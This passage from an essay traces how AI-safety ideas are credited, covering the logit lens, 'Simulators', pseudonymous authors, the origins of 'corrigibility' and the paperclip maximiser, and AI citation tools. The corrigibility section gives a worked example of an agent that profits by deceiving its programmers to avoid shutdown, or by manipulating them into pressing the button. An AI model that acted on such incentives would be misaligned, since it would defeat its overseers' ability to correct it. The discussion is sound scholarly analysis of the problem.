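Here *h* is the state, LayerNorm rescales its numbers, and *W* is the model's output matrix. The calculation leaves out what the remaining layers would have added.

Suppose a toy model has a two-word vocabulary, "cat" and "dog". Halfway through the network, the lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 2, which softmax converts to 27 and 73 percent. At the end, "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 1, or 88 and 12 percent. The prediction changes from "dog" to "cat" in the second half of the network, which the final output alone would not show.

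In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave rough guesses, and the guesses often approached the final answer well before the last layer. For example, when the text broke off after "aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor" and a later one as "autoregressive". nostalgebraist had not seen the observation elsewhere and warned that the lens showed only some of the information in the model's states.

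The post's original plots compared each layer with the final output and seemed to show that the model discarded its input almost immediately. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing the layers with the input as well. The new plots showed that some input tokens survived better than the original plots had implied. nostalgebraist added a section on this and thanked both commenters by username, but a citation of the post credits neither of them.

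### How papers cite the logit lens

The best-known extension came from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but was unreliable on several newer models. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adjusts the state before decoding it:

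*TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)*

Training chooses a separate *A* and *b* for each layer so that the result is as close as possible to the model's final output. This corrects for differences in how the layers represent information.

Belrose and colleagues credit the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens in 2020 and with finding in 2021 that its simple form fails on the GPT-Neo models. They also name four groups that had already used the logit lens.

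Papers from 2026 still cite the post, though not always in the same way. They include *C-ΔΘ*, about making models refuse selected requests, *The Latin Substrate*, about how models choose between writing systems, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, about a newer lens. Two others are *What Survives Distillation?*, which compares GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, which explains the logit lens in a general account of language models.

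| Work | Author it names | How it credits the post |
|---|---|---|
| *C-ΔΘ* | nostalgebraist | Title, year and "LessWrong", but no web address |
| *The Latin Substrate* | Nostalgebraist | Author and year in the text, with a capital letter |
| *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* | nostalgebraist | Title, year, "LessWrong" and web address |
| *What Survives Distillation?* | nostalgebraist, alongside Belrose and colleagues | Calls the method the "tuned logit lens" but gives the formula for the plain one |
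| *Agentic Large Language Models* | None | Web address in a footnote |

The capital letter probably makes no difference to a database. The footnote matters more because it omits nostalgebraist's username and gives them no countable citation. The combined citation in *What Survives Distillation?* makes it hard to tell which group invented the method the paper used.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite nostalgebraist in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which uses colours to separate formally published work from blog posts, preprints and technical reports without peer review. They warn readers not to assume that unreviewed work is worse, and note that leading research organisations may have reviewed some of it internally. A pseudonymous post has no organisation to vouch for it, but other researchers have tested nostalgebraist's logit lens through six years of use, far more thoroughly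 than two or three referees could have.

Teaching materials can be less careful about names. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, tells students that the logit lens came from "an anonymous blog post", which leaves them without a name to cite. The post was pseudonymous, and the username is at the top of the page. The same passage calls it the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a GPT-like model. This overstates its novelty, because the post itself mentions earlier work on the inside of transformers, the type of network that GPT-2 uses.

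A current citation count for the post is hard to find. More than 60 forum posts and comments link to it, the latest from July 2026, but citation databases do not normally count such links. The examples above show that researchers will cite a username for a useful method, but not how many used the method without citing anyone.

### "Simulators"

On 2 September 2022, the pseudonymous author janus published the LessWrong post "Simulators". Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed systems that pursue a goal, follow orders or answer questions. In his January 2023 essay *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander explained janus's argument that GPT is none of these.

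Janus described a model trained to predict text as a simulator, and the characters in its text as simulacra. Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which governs both a person and a rock and does not share the person's goals. A model can write a story in which two characters want opposite things, so neither character's aims are the model's own. The model could in principle simulate characters with any goals, including dangerous ones.

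The post credited earlier writers. It quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's comparison of GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, and it reproduced a short 2019 post by Gurkenglas about what a much better text predictor could do. Gurkenglas also wrote the comment that improved the logit lens post, and anyone can connect the two contributions because both were made under the same username.

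Some readers doubted how much the theory explained. One objected that attributing an answer to a simulacrum does not explain why the model gave it.

The idea reached a much wider academic audience through *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds released as a preprint in May 2023 and published in *Nature* later that year. They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, or more precisely as keeping many possible roles open at once, and illustrated this with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays honestly chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot need not choose one and only has to give answers that are consistent with one another. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers.

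The preprint cites janus twice, once for the idea of many simultaneous simulacra and once for describing a model as a simulator. It credits a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell for the related picture of a conversation as a tree of possible worlds. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, Shanahan writes that the role-play approach "draws heavily" on "Simulators". This acknowledgement is stronger than two citations among dozens, but only the citations can add to a citation count.

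Later authors can then credit the *Nature* paper alone. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) explains "the simulacra and simulator framing" and attributes it there to Shanahan and colleagues. Readers can follow the attribution to a good account of the idea, but they can't learn from it who proposed the idea. *Where is the Mind?*, by contrast, refers back to the simulator framework itself.

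The pseudonym may not be why janus sometimes goes unmentioned. Even when a post's writer uses their full name, authors sometimes cite a later paper instead, as with Turner's work on activation steering. A paper in *Nature* would probably have attracted many of these citations no matter who wrote the post.

### Usernames in reference lists

Reference styles assume that an author has a surname and initials, but a username has neither. Shanahan and colleagues handled this sensibly in their reference list by giving "Janus" as the author, followed by the title, the forum, the exact date and a web address. They also gave the name of another forum author, Cleo Nardo, in full, while shortening other first names to initials. Writers who follow this example don't need to guess whether a forum name is real or which part of it is a surname.

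Some pseudonyms are easier to search for than others. A search for "nostalgebraist" brings up few unrelated results, but Janus is also a Roman god, a surname and a DeepSeek image model. Someone choosing a pseudonym for research should probably search for it first.

Changing accounts can also split an author's record. The author nostalgebraist posted for a time as nostalgebraist2point0, then regained access to the original account and noted on its page that both belonged to the same person. Citation software will not combine the two records, though a reader who sees the note can.

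Splitting work between two names can lower an author's apparent standing. The h-index, a common summary of citations, is the largest number *h* for which someone has *h* works with at least *h* citations each. Suppose Ben Ortiz has three posts as "deadline_ben" with 12, 9 and 4 citations, and three papers under his own name with 10, 6 and 3. Each name has an h-index of 3. Together, the six works have an h-index of 4 and 44 citations, but a hiring committee that sees only his papers will count 19 citations.

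### Affiliations and conflicts of interest

A pseudonymous author can state an affiliation, but readers may be unable to check it. In "Simulators", janus wrote that the work was done at Conjecture and thanked several people by name. These details make the claim more credible, because the company or those people could have objected if it were false. A statement such as "I work at a large laboratory" gives readers much less evidence.

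Financial interests are even harder to check. nostalgebraist's page states, "I have signed no contracts or agreements whose existence I cannot mention." Readers who trust the author's record may well believe this useful disclosure, but a journal could not check it against an employment history, as it could for a named author.

One person with two names can also look like two independent sources. If Ortiz published an experiment under his own name and a favourable replication as "deadline_ben", a survey might cite both as separate evidence. As a conference reviewer, he could ask authors to cite the "deadline_ben" post without revealing that it was his. Reviewers can also abuse their position to get citations for work published under their own names, but an editor is more likely to notice.

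Pseudonyms have one advantage in anonymous review. If Ortiz submits a paper that cites posts he wrote as "deadline_ben", a reviewer who follows the link will not learn his name.

### What journals and conferences require

Some authorship rules are hard for a pseudonymous author to meet, even when they do not mention pseudonyms. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many journals use, requires authors to contribute substantially, help write or revise the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work. A pseudonymous researcher can do the first three without revealing their name. Accountability is harder, because an editor investigating suspicious data may need to contact the author's employer.

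The main machine learning conferences manage submissions through OpenReview, a website where authors enter their names, email addresses and employment history. The conferences use this information to avoid assigning a paper to reviewers who are an author's colleagues or recent collaborators. This check does not work if an author gives an invented name and no history.

A pseudonym is also risky on arXiv. Its registration rules forbid people to misrepresent their identity or affiliation, and doing so can lead to permanent suspension. An author who wants a pen name should ask the moderators first instead of using a made-up but plausible name and university.

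Serious journals have published pseudonymous work before. Gosset published his best-known paper as "Student" in *Biometrika* in 1908. In 2012, the *Annals of Mathematics* published a proof by "D. H. J. Polymath", a collective name for people who had worked on the problem in public on mathematicians' blogs. In both cases, the editors could find out who was responsible. An author who will tell the editor their name, but not the public, therefore has a better case for using a pseudonym than someone who will tell nobody.

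### Claiming the work later

An author with a stable pseudonym can usually claim the work later by linking from the old account to a page under their legal name. That page should link back, since otherwise anyone who gained control of the account could attribute its posts to somebody else. The author can then add the posts to a Google Scholar profile and list the pseudonym under other names in ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a persistent identifier.

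These steps do not change papers that already cite the pseudonym. Statisticians still use "Student's t-test" more than a century after Gosset's paper, although his identity is known. Authors who reveal their identity may do best to keep the old name visible. Scott Alexander made his surname public in 2021 but kept writing under the name his readers knew.

An anonymous author has no account to log in to, but can prepare a proof in advance. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and it is practically impossible to recover the text from the code. If Ana wanted to post her chatbot test anonymously, she could calculate:

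*code = hash("Ana wrote this comment" + a long random string)*

She would put the code at the end of the comment and keep the sentence and the random string private. If she revealed them years later, anyone could repeat the calculation and get the same code. The random string would stop people from identifying her by trying likely names. She should also archive the comment immediately, so nobody can suspect her of adding the code afterwards.

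### Identification by language models

Authors may no longer be able to choose when to reveal their identities. Branwen's bibliography *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023, still being updated in July 2026) collects reports of language models identifying who wrote a text or inferring personal details from it. In 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that an AI model could identify her from 150 words. Other entries from that year report that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify the forum users Linch and Olli Järviniemi.

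These cases show that the model can identify some writers, but not how often it succeeds. All three people have published a lot under the names the model recognised, so it had plenty of their writing to learn from. People are also more likely to report a surprising success than an ordinary failure. Someone who has never published under their own name should be harder to identify, because the model has nothing to compare the pseudonymous text with.

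A model used to identify pseudonymous authors can also name the wrong person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that widely published authors wrote 200 of 1,000 pseudonymous posts. The model correctly names the author of 80 percent of these and names nobody for the rest. It has no way of knowing who wrote the other 800 posts, but it wrongly names a well-known writer for 10 percent of them. That gives 160 correct names and 80 wrong ones, so an employer who treated the model's answers as proof would blame the wrong person in one case out of three.

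Disguising their style would only partly protect authors, because the content can also help identify them. In 2025, Gross reported that OpenAI's o3 had profiled him from his saved links alone. An alignment post can reveal which models its author has access to, which unpublished results they know about and which conferences they attended. An author could have a language model disguise their style, but removing these details might also remove the evidence for the argument.

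A pseudonym still keeps an author's name out of ordinary search results and reference lists. This may be enough for someone who mainly wants readers to judge the work without knowing who wrote it. It is much weaker protection for someone who could lose their job if a colleague used a chatbot to identify them from the post, especially if they also publish under their own name. Deleting the post may not help, because better models can still examine archived copies.

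## Ideas from private documents, comments and conversations

An idea from a shared document, chat channel or conversation may have no public page or date, unlike a pseudonymous post, so tracing its origin often depends on what somebody remembers or chooses to release.

### What evidence survives

| Where the idea circulated | What usually survives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | The current text, plus a version history for people with editing rights | Ordinary readers can't see when the author added a paragraph |
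| Public comment | Text, name and date | The author may edit or delete it, and it is hard to find |
| Mailing list | Dated messages in an archive | The archive may be private or closed to search engines |
| Chat channel | Messages with the time of sending | Only members can read them, and some services remove old ones |
| Conversation | Memories, and any notes or emails from soon afterwards | Nobody has the exact words |

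Even a good record shows only that someone had an idea by a certain date, not when they first had it. Someone who posted a comment about an idea in May might already have been discussing it with colleagues for a year.

### Forms of credit

Suppose Ana Silva, the programmer in the invented example, had suggested the false-deadline test to Ben Ortiz over lunch instead of in a comment. If Ben later wrote a paper about it, he could credit her in several ways.

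| Form of credit | What it looks like | What citation databases count for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Her name is in the author list | Every citation of the paper |
| Acknowledgement | "We thank Ana Silva for suggesting the false deadline" | Nothing |
| Personal communication | "(A. Silva, personal communication, 3 March 2025)" | Nothing |
| Link to a comment, if she also wrote one | A link in the text or a footnote | Nothing, unless the comment has its own reference entry |
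| Contributor-role statement | "Conceptualization: A.S. and B.O." | Nothing beyond what she gets as a coauthor |

Personal communications don't add to citation counts because the common reference styles leave them out of the reference list, since readers can't look them up. Contributor-role statements list what each person did, often using a standard set of 14 roles called CRediT. One role, conceptualization, covers having the idea. But these statements usually include only the paper's authors, and a citation counts equally for all of them, whatever their roles.

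Only co-authorship reliably adds to Ana's citation count, and one suggestion over lunch rarely justifies it. Under the medical journal editors' criteria, someone who contributed substantially to the conception of a study should get the chance to help write and approve the paper, and so to qualify as an author. Machine learning conferences mostly leave the decision to the authors. If Ben does all the work after the lunch, an acknowledgement that describes Ana's contribution is probably fair.

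An acknowledgement can also be too vague to identify anyone. Daniel Tan, an AI safety researcher, ends one of the short pieces in *Notes* (Tan, 2026) by thanking "Bilal" for useful discussion. Readers who don't know Tan can't tell which Bilal he meant or what Bilal contributed.

### "Corrigibility"

A corrigible AI system cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the word this technical meaning and studied a simple case with a shutdown button. Their agent pursues its ordinary goal unless somebody presses the button, in which case it gets a fixed reward for shutting down.

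The size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50 percent chance of pressing the button. For 1 point, the agent can deceive them and cut the chance to 10 percent. If the shutdown reward is 4, deception pays:

*leave them alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7*

*deceive them: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5*

If the reward is 20, the agent does better by getting people to press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of these results and listed five conditions that a full solution should meet, but they found no solution that met all five.

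The four authors have a clear claim to this analysis, but the origin of the name is disputed. A later forum post credited it to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, objected. He remembered coining it himself, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he warned that his memory was fallible. Another participant was 94 percent confident that Miles had suggested the name on Facebook, but had trouble finding the thread. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had also credited Miles in a 2017 post, three years after the event.

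Someone then found the comment. In May 2014, Yudkowsky had asked on Facebook for help naming the concept, and Miles had proposed "Corrigible Reasoning". MIRI announced the paper, which uses the same phrase, about five months later. Yudkowsky accepted that Miles had invented the word but pointed out that naming a concept is different from inventing it. The post's author changed the sentence to credit Miles with the name and MIRI with the earlier discussion of the idea.

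This is the best documented of the three disputed origins covered here, but the documentation still depended on a Facebook comment that one reader remembered well enough to look for. Yudkowsky's request for a name also supports his account, because it shows that he already had a concept to name.

Later papers tend to cite the 2015 paper. Nayebi (2026), for example, cites it as the source of the five conditions it uses. That citation is correct, but such citations will never lead readers to Miles. An author who discusses the term's history could credit him in half a sentence.

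### "AI alignment"

The evidence for who coined the term "AI alignment" is much weaker. In the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone from MIRI recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Another participant asked Russell about this at an event and reported that he denied coining it.

The forum user davidad gave a different history of the term in an answer to *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. In this account, Russell used the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took it from that essay, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. davidad also found a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter about "value alignment", which had 18 citations when davidad wrote, but left open whether Russell had got the phrase from it.

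Drafts of MIRI's research agenda are the best evidence of timing. The agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay also appeared in November, so MIRI could have taken the term from the essay or from a private suggestion. An email from Russell dated before the essay would help to show which happened, but nobody in these discussions produced one.

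The drafts also show that the word was in use before it became a name. Earlier versions described systems as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and older MIRI papers occasionally mentioned aligning AI with human values. Someone could have suggested the name without feeling that they had invented anything, so Russell's reported denial is compatible with MIRI's recollection, although one of the two could be wrong. Memories also differ within MIRI. In a longer account, Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation because he and MIRI both disliked Nick Bostrom's phrase "the control problem". Nate Soares skimmed that account and said it didn't quite match his recollection.

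The earliest known use of "value alignment" is in the 2002 paper. MIRI began using "aligned" as its main term for the goal in late 2014. The evidence doesn't support naming one person as the inventor of "AI alignment".

Even the first public version of MIRI's agenda was briefly hard to find. MIRI had replaced it with a 2017 rewrite under a new title, and one participant thought the original was no longer online. The person from MIRI supplied the file and set up a page listing obsolete versions of the institute's papers. Other organisations that revise their reports could easily do the same.

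### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which destroys everything else in the process. Many people credit it to the philosopher Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence that turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other subjects but gives no source for the paperclips.

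Yudkowsky had mentioned the idea earlier, in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, where he wrote of a pure intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom wrote his paper for a conference that began on 28 July, and archived copies of his home page show that he put it online between 29 July and 5 August. Yudkowsky therefore made the earliest known public statement of the idea, by more than four months. But Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, possibly before March, so the dates don't show who thought of the idea first. The two men knew each other's work, and one may have heard the example from the other in an unrecorded conversation.

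Yudkowsky has been fairly careful about claiming to have originated the idea. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he said, "As far as I know, it's me", and added that it could still be Bostrom. In 2023, he offered $200 for an earlier mailing list message that he remembered writing, but nobody seems to have claimed the money.

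A forum user had Anthropic's model Claude search the archives of Extropians and of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Claude found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. It also wrongly dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing about "a paperclip optimization process" there on 15 February, in a message headed *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. That message quotes an earlier one about paperclips.

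A search that missed these messages could have missed others. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that the archives contain an earlier message. If a search would find such a message 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5 percent. If it would find one only 60 percent of the time, the chance is still about 29 percent. "No earlier mention found" therefore means little without some estimate of how likely the search was to find one.

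The meaning of the example is also disputed. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that his original worry was about an AI that ends up with an essentially random goal, best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when designing the goal. The surviving messages only partly support Yudkowsky's account. In the March 2003 message, he doesn't mention molecules or where the goal came from. In February 2004, he wrote that people who want something other than paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which fits either version. He may well have explained the molecular version in the message he is still looking for, but so far the evidence for it is his memory.

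Credit for the example has changed accordingly. In the edit history of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* page, one version names Bostrom as the first to describe it, a later one credits conversations between the two men, and a third credits Yudkowsky's mailing list message. Outside the forums, Bostrom still gets most of the credit. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter, attributes the thought experiment to him and describes an AI tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output, although the story in the 2003 paper does not start with such a factory.

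Bostrom's version may have become better known partly because it was easier to find. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI risk opportunity* explained that the website hosting the Extropians archive had blocked search engines from indexing it for years. The commenter made a searchable copy and asked why the post's author thought the messages from before 1998 were supposed to be private. Publishing old messages can settle who had an idea first, but people may have written them for a small group and never expected strangers to quote them.

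### Reports that circulate as shared documents

Some of the field's best-known reports first became public as Google documents. On 18 September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy posted a link on LessWrong to a draft report that forecast when AI might transform the economy. She asked readers not to share it superficially, for example by posting its main graphs on social media, because it might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's official view. Researchers cited it anyway, usually as "Cotra, 2020". Citing the draft was reasonable, since she had made it public and they were relying on it, but they should have told readers it was a draft.

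The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, likewise released *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as a Google document in December 2021, with an announcement on the forums. The report, by Paul Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu, is about how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. Papers on the problem cite the report directly.

In both cases, the announcement gives a firm public date, so there is little doubt about who released what. Neither date shows when the ideas began. Drafts of this kind often pass between colleagues for months, and a reviewer may suggest a whole argument in a margin comment. Once an author marks the comment as resolved, it disappears from the margin, and a reader with view-only access cannot check who proposed the change.

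Citation databases handle these reports badly because some authors cite the document and others cite its announcement, which can split the citation count. An author can help by keeping a fixed PDF of each public version, putting a suggested reference on the first page, and thanking reviewers for specific points.

### Unpublished work inside laboratories

In May 2026, Tan guessed that AI laboratories have an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. He thought this might explain why an Anthropic post about shaping its model's motivations gave so little detail. He gave no example of a withheld result. The guess is plausible, since companies do keep training methods secret, but outsiders cannot tell how much alignment research is withheld for this reason.

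Suppose Chen's group had run the false-deadline test in January 2025, two months before Ana's comment, and described it in a confidential memo. Ana would still have priority because she made the idea public first. The memo would matter only if someone accused Chen's group of copying her.

Even then, the group may be unable to use the memo, because it may contain other secrets or a former employee may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Researchers can sometimes make a brief public statement at the time, like the Anthropic researcher's comment under the 2022 report on sparse autoencoders. The laboratory could also publish a hash of the memo, as in the method for anonymous authors, and reveal the text later. But a laboratory could publish hashes of hundreds of vague memos and reveal only those that matched somebody else's discovery, so the group should get credit only for what it had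 worked out in the memo.

If Chen's group eventually publishes, it should cite Ana even though the group had the idea first. It could add that it had run a similar test internally in January 2025, but readers can't verify that, and the group should not expect them to treat it as equal to a public record. Similarly, laboratory employees who review conference papers may know that a submission repeats an internal result, but it would be unfair to call the submission unoriginal because of work that its authors could not have read.

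Secrecy also harms the people who did the original work. If an outsider publishes first, a junior researcher at the laboratory may have nothing to show a future employer. Outsiders may avoid a topic because they assume a laboratory has already finished with it. Tan used to drop projects when other people said they would do them, but now thinks this was a mistake. The others might never do the work, or might do a different version. Outsiders have even less reason to drop a project because of results that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

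### Crediting a private source

Roig's example of the plumber suggests that the duty to credit an idea does not depend on where somebody heard it, and that a brief mention can be enough. This duty can conflict with a promise of confidentiality. A laboratory employee who made a useful suggestion at a party could get into trouble if a paper thanks them for it by name. People may also object to being credited with a half-formed remark, especially if the author has misunderstood it.

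Asking permission solves most of these problems. The medical journal editors advise authors to get written permission before citing a personal communication, and to have the source confirm that it is accurate. Written confirmation also makes it harder to fabricate a supporting remark from an eminent colleague. If the source wants to stay anonymous, the author can write that "a colleague suggested this test". The source gets no usable credit, but readers won't assume that the author thought of the test. If even this would reveal a secret, the author may have to leave the idea out.

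Some forum authors handle private or obscure sources well. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* expands a comment that the post's author thought more people should read. The title names Kulveit, who commented on a draft, and the post includes a warning that it may not represent his views accurately. When MIRI published chat logs of a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, the editors marked which text came from the chat and which from a shared document, added timestamps where they had reordered the text, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited.

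A short public note is often the easiest way to create a dated record. In November 2025, Tan posted one proposing the name "functional interpretability" for studying what a model does without looking inside it. He quoted and credited the comment by L Rudolf L that had shaped his description. He also said that he wasn't claiming much novelty and was writing the note so he could point to it later. In the invented example, Ben could have posted a similar note on the evening after the lunch, with Ana's permission.

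Memory is less reliable than such notes. Yudkowsky misremembered the origin of the term "corrigibility" despite being involved from the start, and he changed his mind only because the comment survived. An author who is unsure should ask the other person what they remember, search old messages, and state any remaining doubt. Ben could write, "I believe Ana Silva suggested the false deadline in early 2025, though neither of us kept a record."

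## How AI search and writing tools affect which sources get credit

A language model can recall a source from training or search for one. Either way, it can omit an idea's source or name the wrong one.

### Recall and live search

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text better, but does not record which page each idea came from. The model can still name an originator if the name and the idea often appear together in its training text. It may therefore connect the logit lens with nostalgebraist, whom many papers cite, but is less likely to connect the hypothetical false-deadline test with Ana, who wrote one comment. When a model has learned little about a subject, it may invent a reference. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to training that rewards fluent, plausible text and penalises the answer "I don't know."

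An AI tool with live search turns a question into search queries, retrieves pages, discards the less useful ones and has a model write an answer with links. The search may miss a forum post, or the model may use the post without linking to it. AI companies often call the links in these answers citations, but citation databases do not count them.

Models seldom give references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, questioned ten models without live search. When the questions did not ask for sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. The software checked only for features such as an author and year or a journal name, so it would have missed an informal remark like "nostalgebraist proposed this." When the questions asked for references, the models invented between 11 and 57 percent of them. Every model invented more when asked for recent work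 than for foundational work. Most of the ten were small or cheap, so leading models may do better.

Live search makes AI tools less likely to invent sources but creates other problems. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 30 percent of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 had no links. Those systems are now out of date. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that the leading models' links nearly always worked and usually led to a relevant page. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time, as judged by a language model. For GPT-5.4, this figure fell from 79 to 17 percent as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. A link to a real post on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the idea came from that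 post.

### Which references models suggest

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, tested GPT-4's recall of the 3,066 references in 166 machine learning papers. They gave it each paper's title, authors, abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the citations, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. About 64 percent of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' actual references.

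The suggestions were also older on average, which gave them more time to collect citations. But the gap remained when the researchers compared works from the same period and when they controlled for venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern. The likely reason is that highly cited papers appear more often in training text.

Algaba and colleagues checked whether a reference existed by looking for it in Semantic Scholar. If GPT-4 had suggested a real forum post that the database lacked, they would have counted it as non-existent.

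All three models are old, but published papers show signs of the same bias. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Real researchers named in these references had 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. This evidence is only suggestive, because newcomers were more likely to include invented references and may cite famous people more often even without a language model.

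*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which newer models chose from a list, which is closer to what happens after a search. In the first, eight models chose the best of ten papers for a question. The researchers then swapped the venues, citation counts and author details of prominent and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The choice changed 39 percent of the time overall and 22 percent for GPT-5.4. Some of these changes may be random, since models can answer the same question differently twice. In the second experiment, the researchers gave middling papers impressive but false details. Some small models then chose those papers more often than expected, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often. The evidence that the leading models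 favor prestigious papers is therefore weak.

Models still favour some papers over others when these details are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 papers on one machine learning topic, replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the venues and citation counts. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly received 30 of the papers at random and could cite up to ten. Each model's twelve most-cited papers received 23 to 30 percent of its citations, compared with about 16 percent if it had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared about 30 times. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers.

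Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were spread about as evenly as random ones. One person did most of that work, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. But if many researchers use these models to choose references, many papers may omit the same works. Neither experiment included forum posts.

### Tools that search only scholarly databases

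Some citation tools can suggest a forum post only if a scholarly database has a record of it. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, an agent built on GPT-4o that searched Semantic Scholar for the paper a passage cited. It found the right paper 35 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people who had two minutes per passage.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model for the same task. They took single-citation sentences from recent conference papers, removed the citation, and trained the model to search Semantic Scholar for the cited work. Building the dataset this way can exclude forum posts.

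They first match each reference to a Semantic Scholar record, using a score that is roughly:

*score = 0.7 × overlap in title words + 0.3 × similarity of the text + 0.05 if the year matches*

They keep the best match if it scores at least 0.55. Suppose a paper cites a forum post that is not in the database, and the closest record has a word overlap of 0.4, a text similarity of 0.5 and the right year. It scores 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.48, so they drop the example. If the post's author later wrote a paper with the same title, that paper would score high enough, and a citation of the post could become an example of citing the paper.

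The search covers only computer science papers, and the work must then appear in the top 20 results for at least one simple query taken from the sentence. Choi and colleagues require this so that every question has an answer the model can find, and they acknowledge that it limits the test to works reachable through Semantic Scholar.

The trained model can answer only with a paper that its search has returned, so its accuracy is the product of two numbers:

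*accuracy = share of works found × share chosen once found*

For the trained model, this is 68.1% × 87.7% = 59.8%. The first number is zero for posts missing from the database, however good the model is at choosing, so a perfect score on the test would not show whether a tool can credit such posts.

The test also treats the original author's choice of citation as the right answer. If a paper on activation steering cites a later paper instead of Turner's post, the model is rewarded for citing the later paper too.

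### AI search engines and ordinary web pages

General AI search engines can link to any page they can retrieve, including pages that were not peer reviewed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 120 questions to ten of these engines in March 2026 and collected 17,211 links to 6,356 websites. The share of links going to the 20 most common sites ranged from 21 percent on DeepSeek to 71 percent on Wenxin, a Chinese service. Reddit was the most linked site on Google AI and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT, where it received only 3 percent of the links.

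The questions were about products, technical documentation, news and opinions, not the origins of research ideas. There seems to be no published figure for how often AI search engines link to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

The researchers also tested how easily new pages get linked. They made up a concept, published articles about it on sites the search engines already favoured, and asked the engines about it for a week. Eight of the ten engines linked to the articles in that time. Once an engine had first linked to them, an average of 63 percent of its answers about the concept included a link. For an opinion topic that was already widely discussed, the figure was 19 percent. In a separate comparison, posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no links within a week, even after the researchers had published 40 of them.

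A forum post that coins a new term may therefore be easy to find at first, because few other pages use the term. But the same weakness lets people plant false claims about who invented something. Someone could also copy an idea from a small blog onto a popular site, and search engines might then link to the copy. This is an inference from the WordPress result, and an established blog might do better than the researchers' site did.

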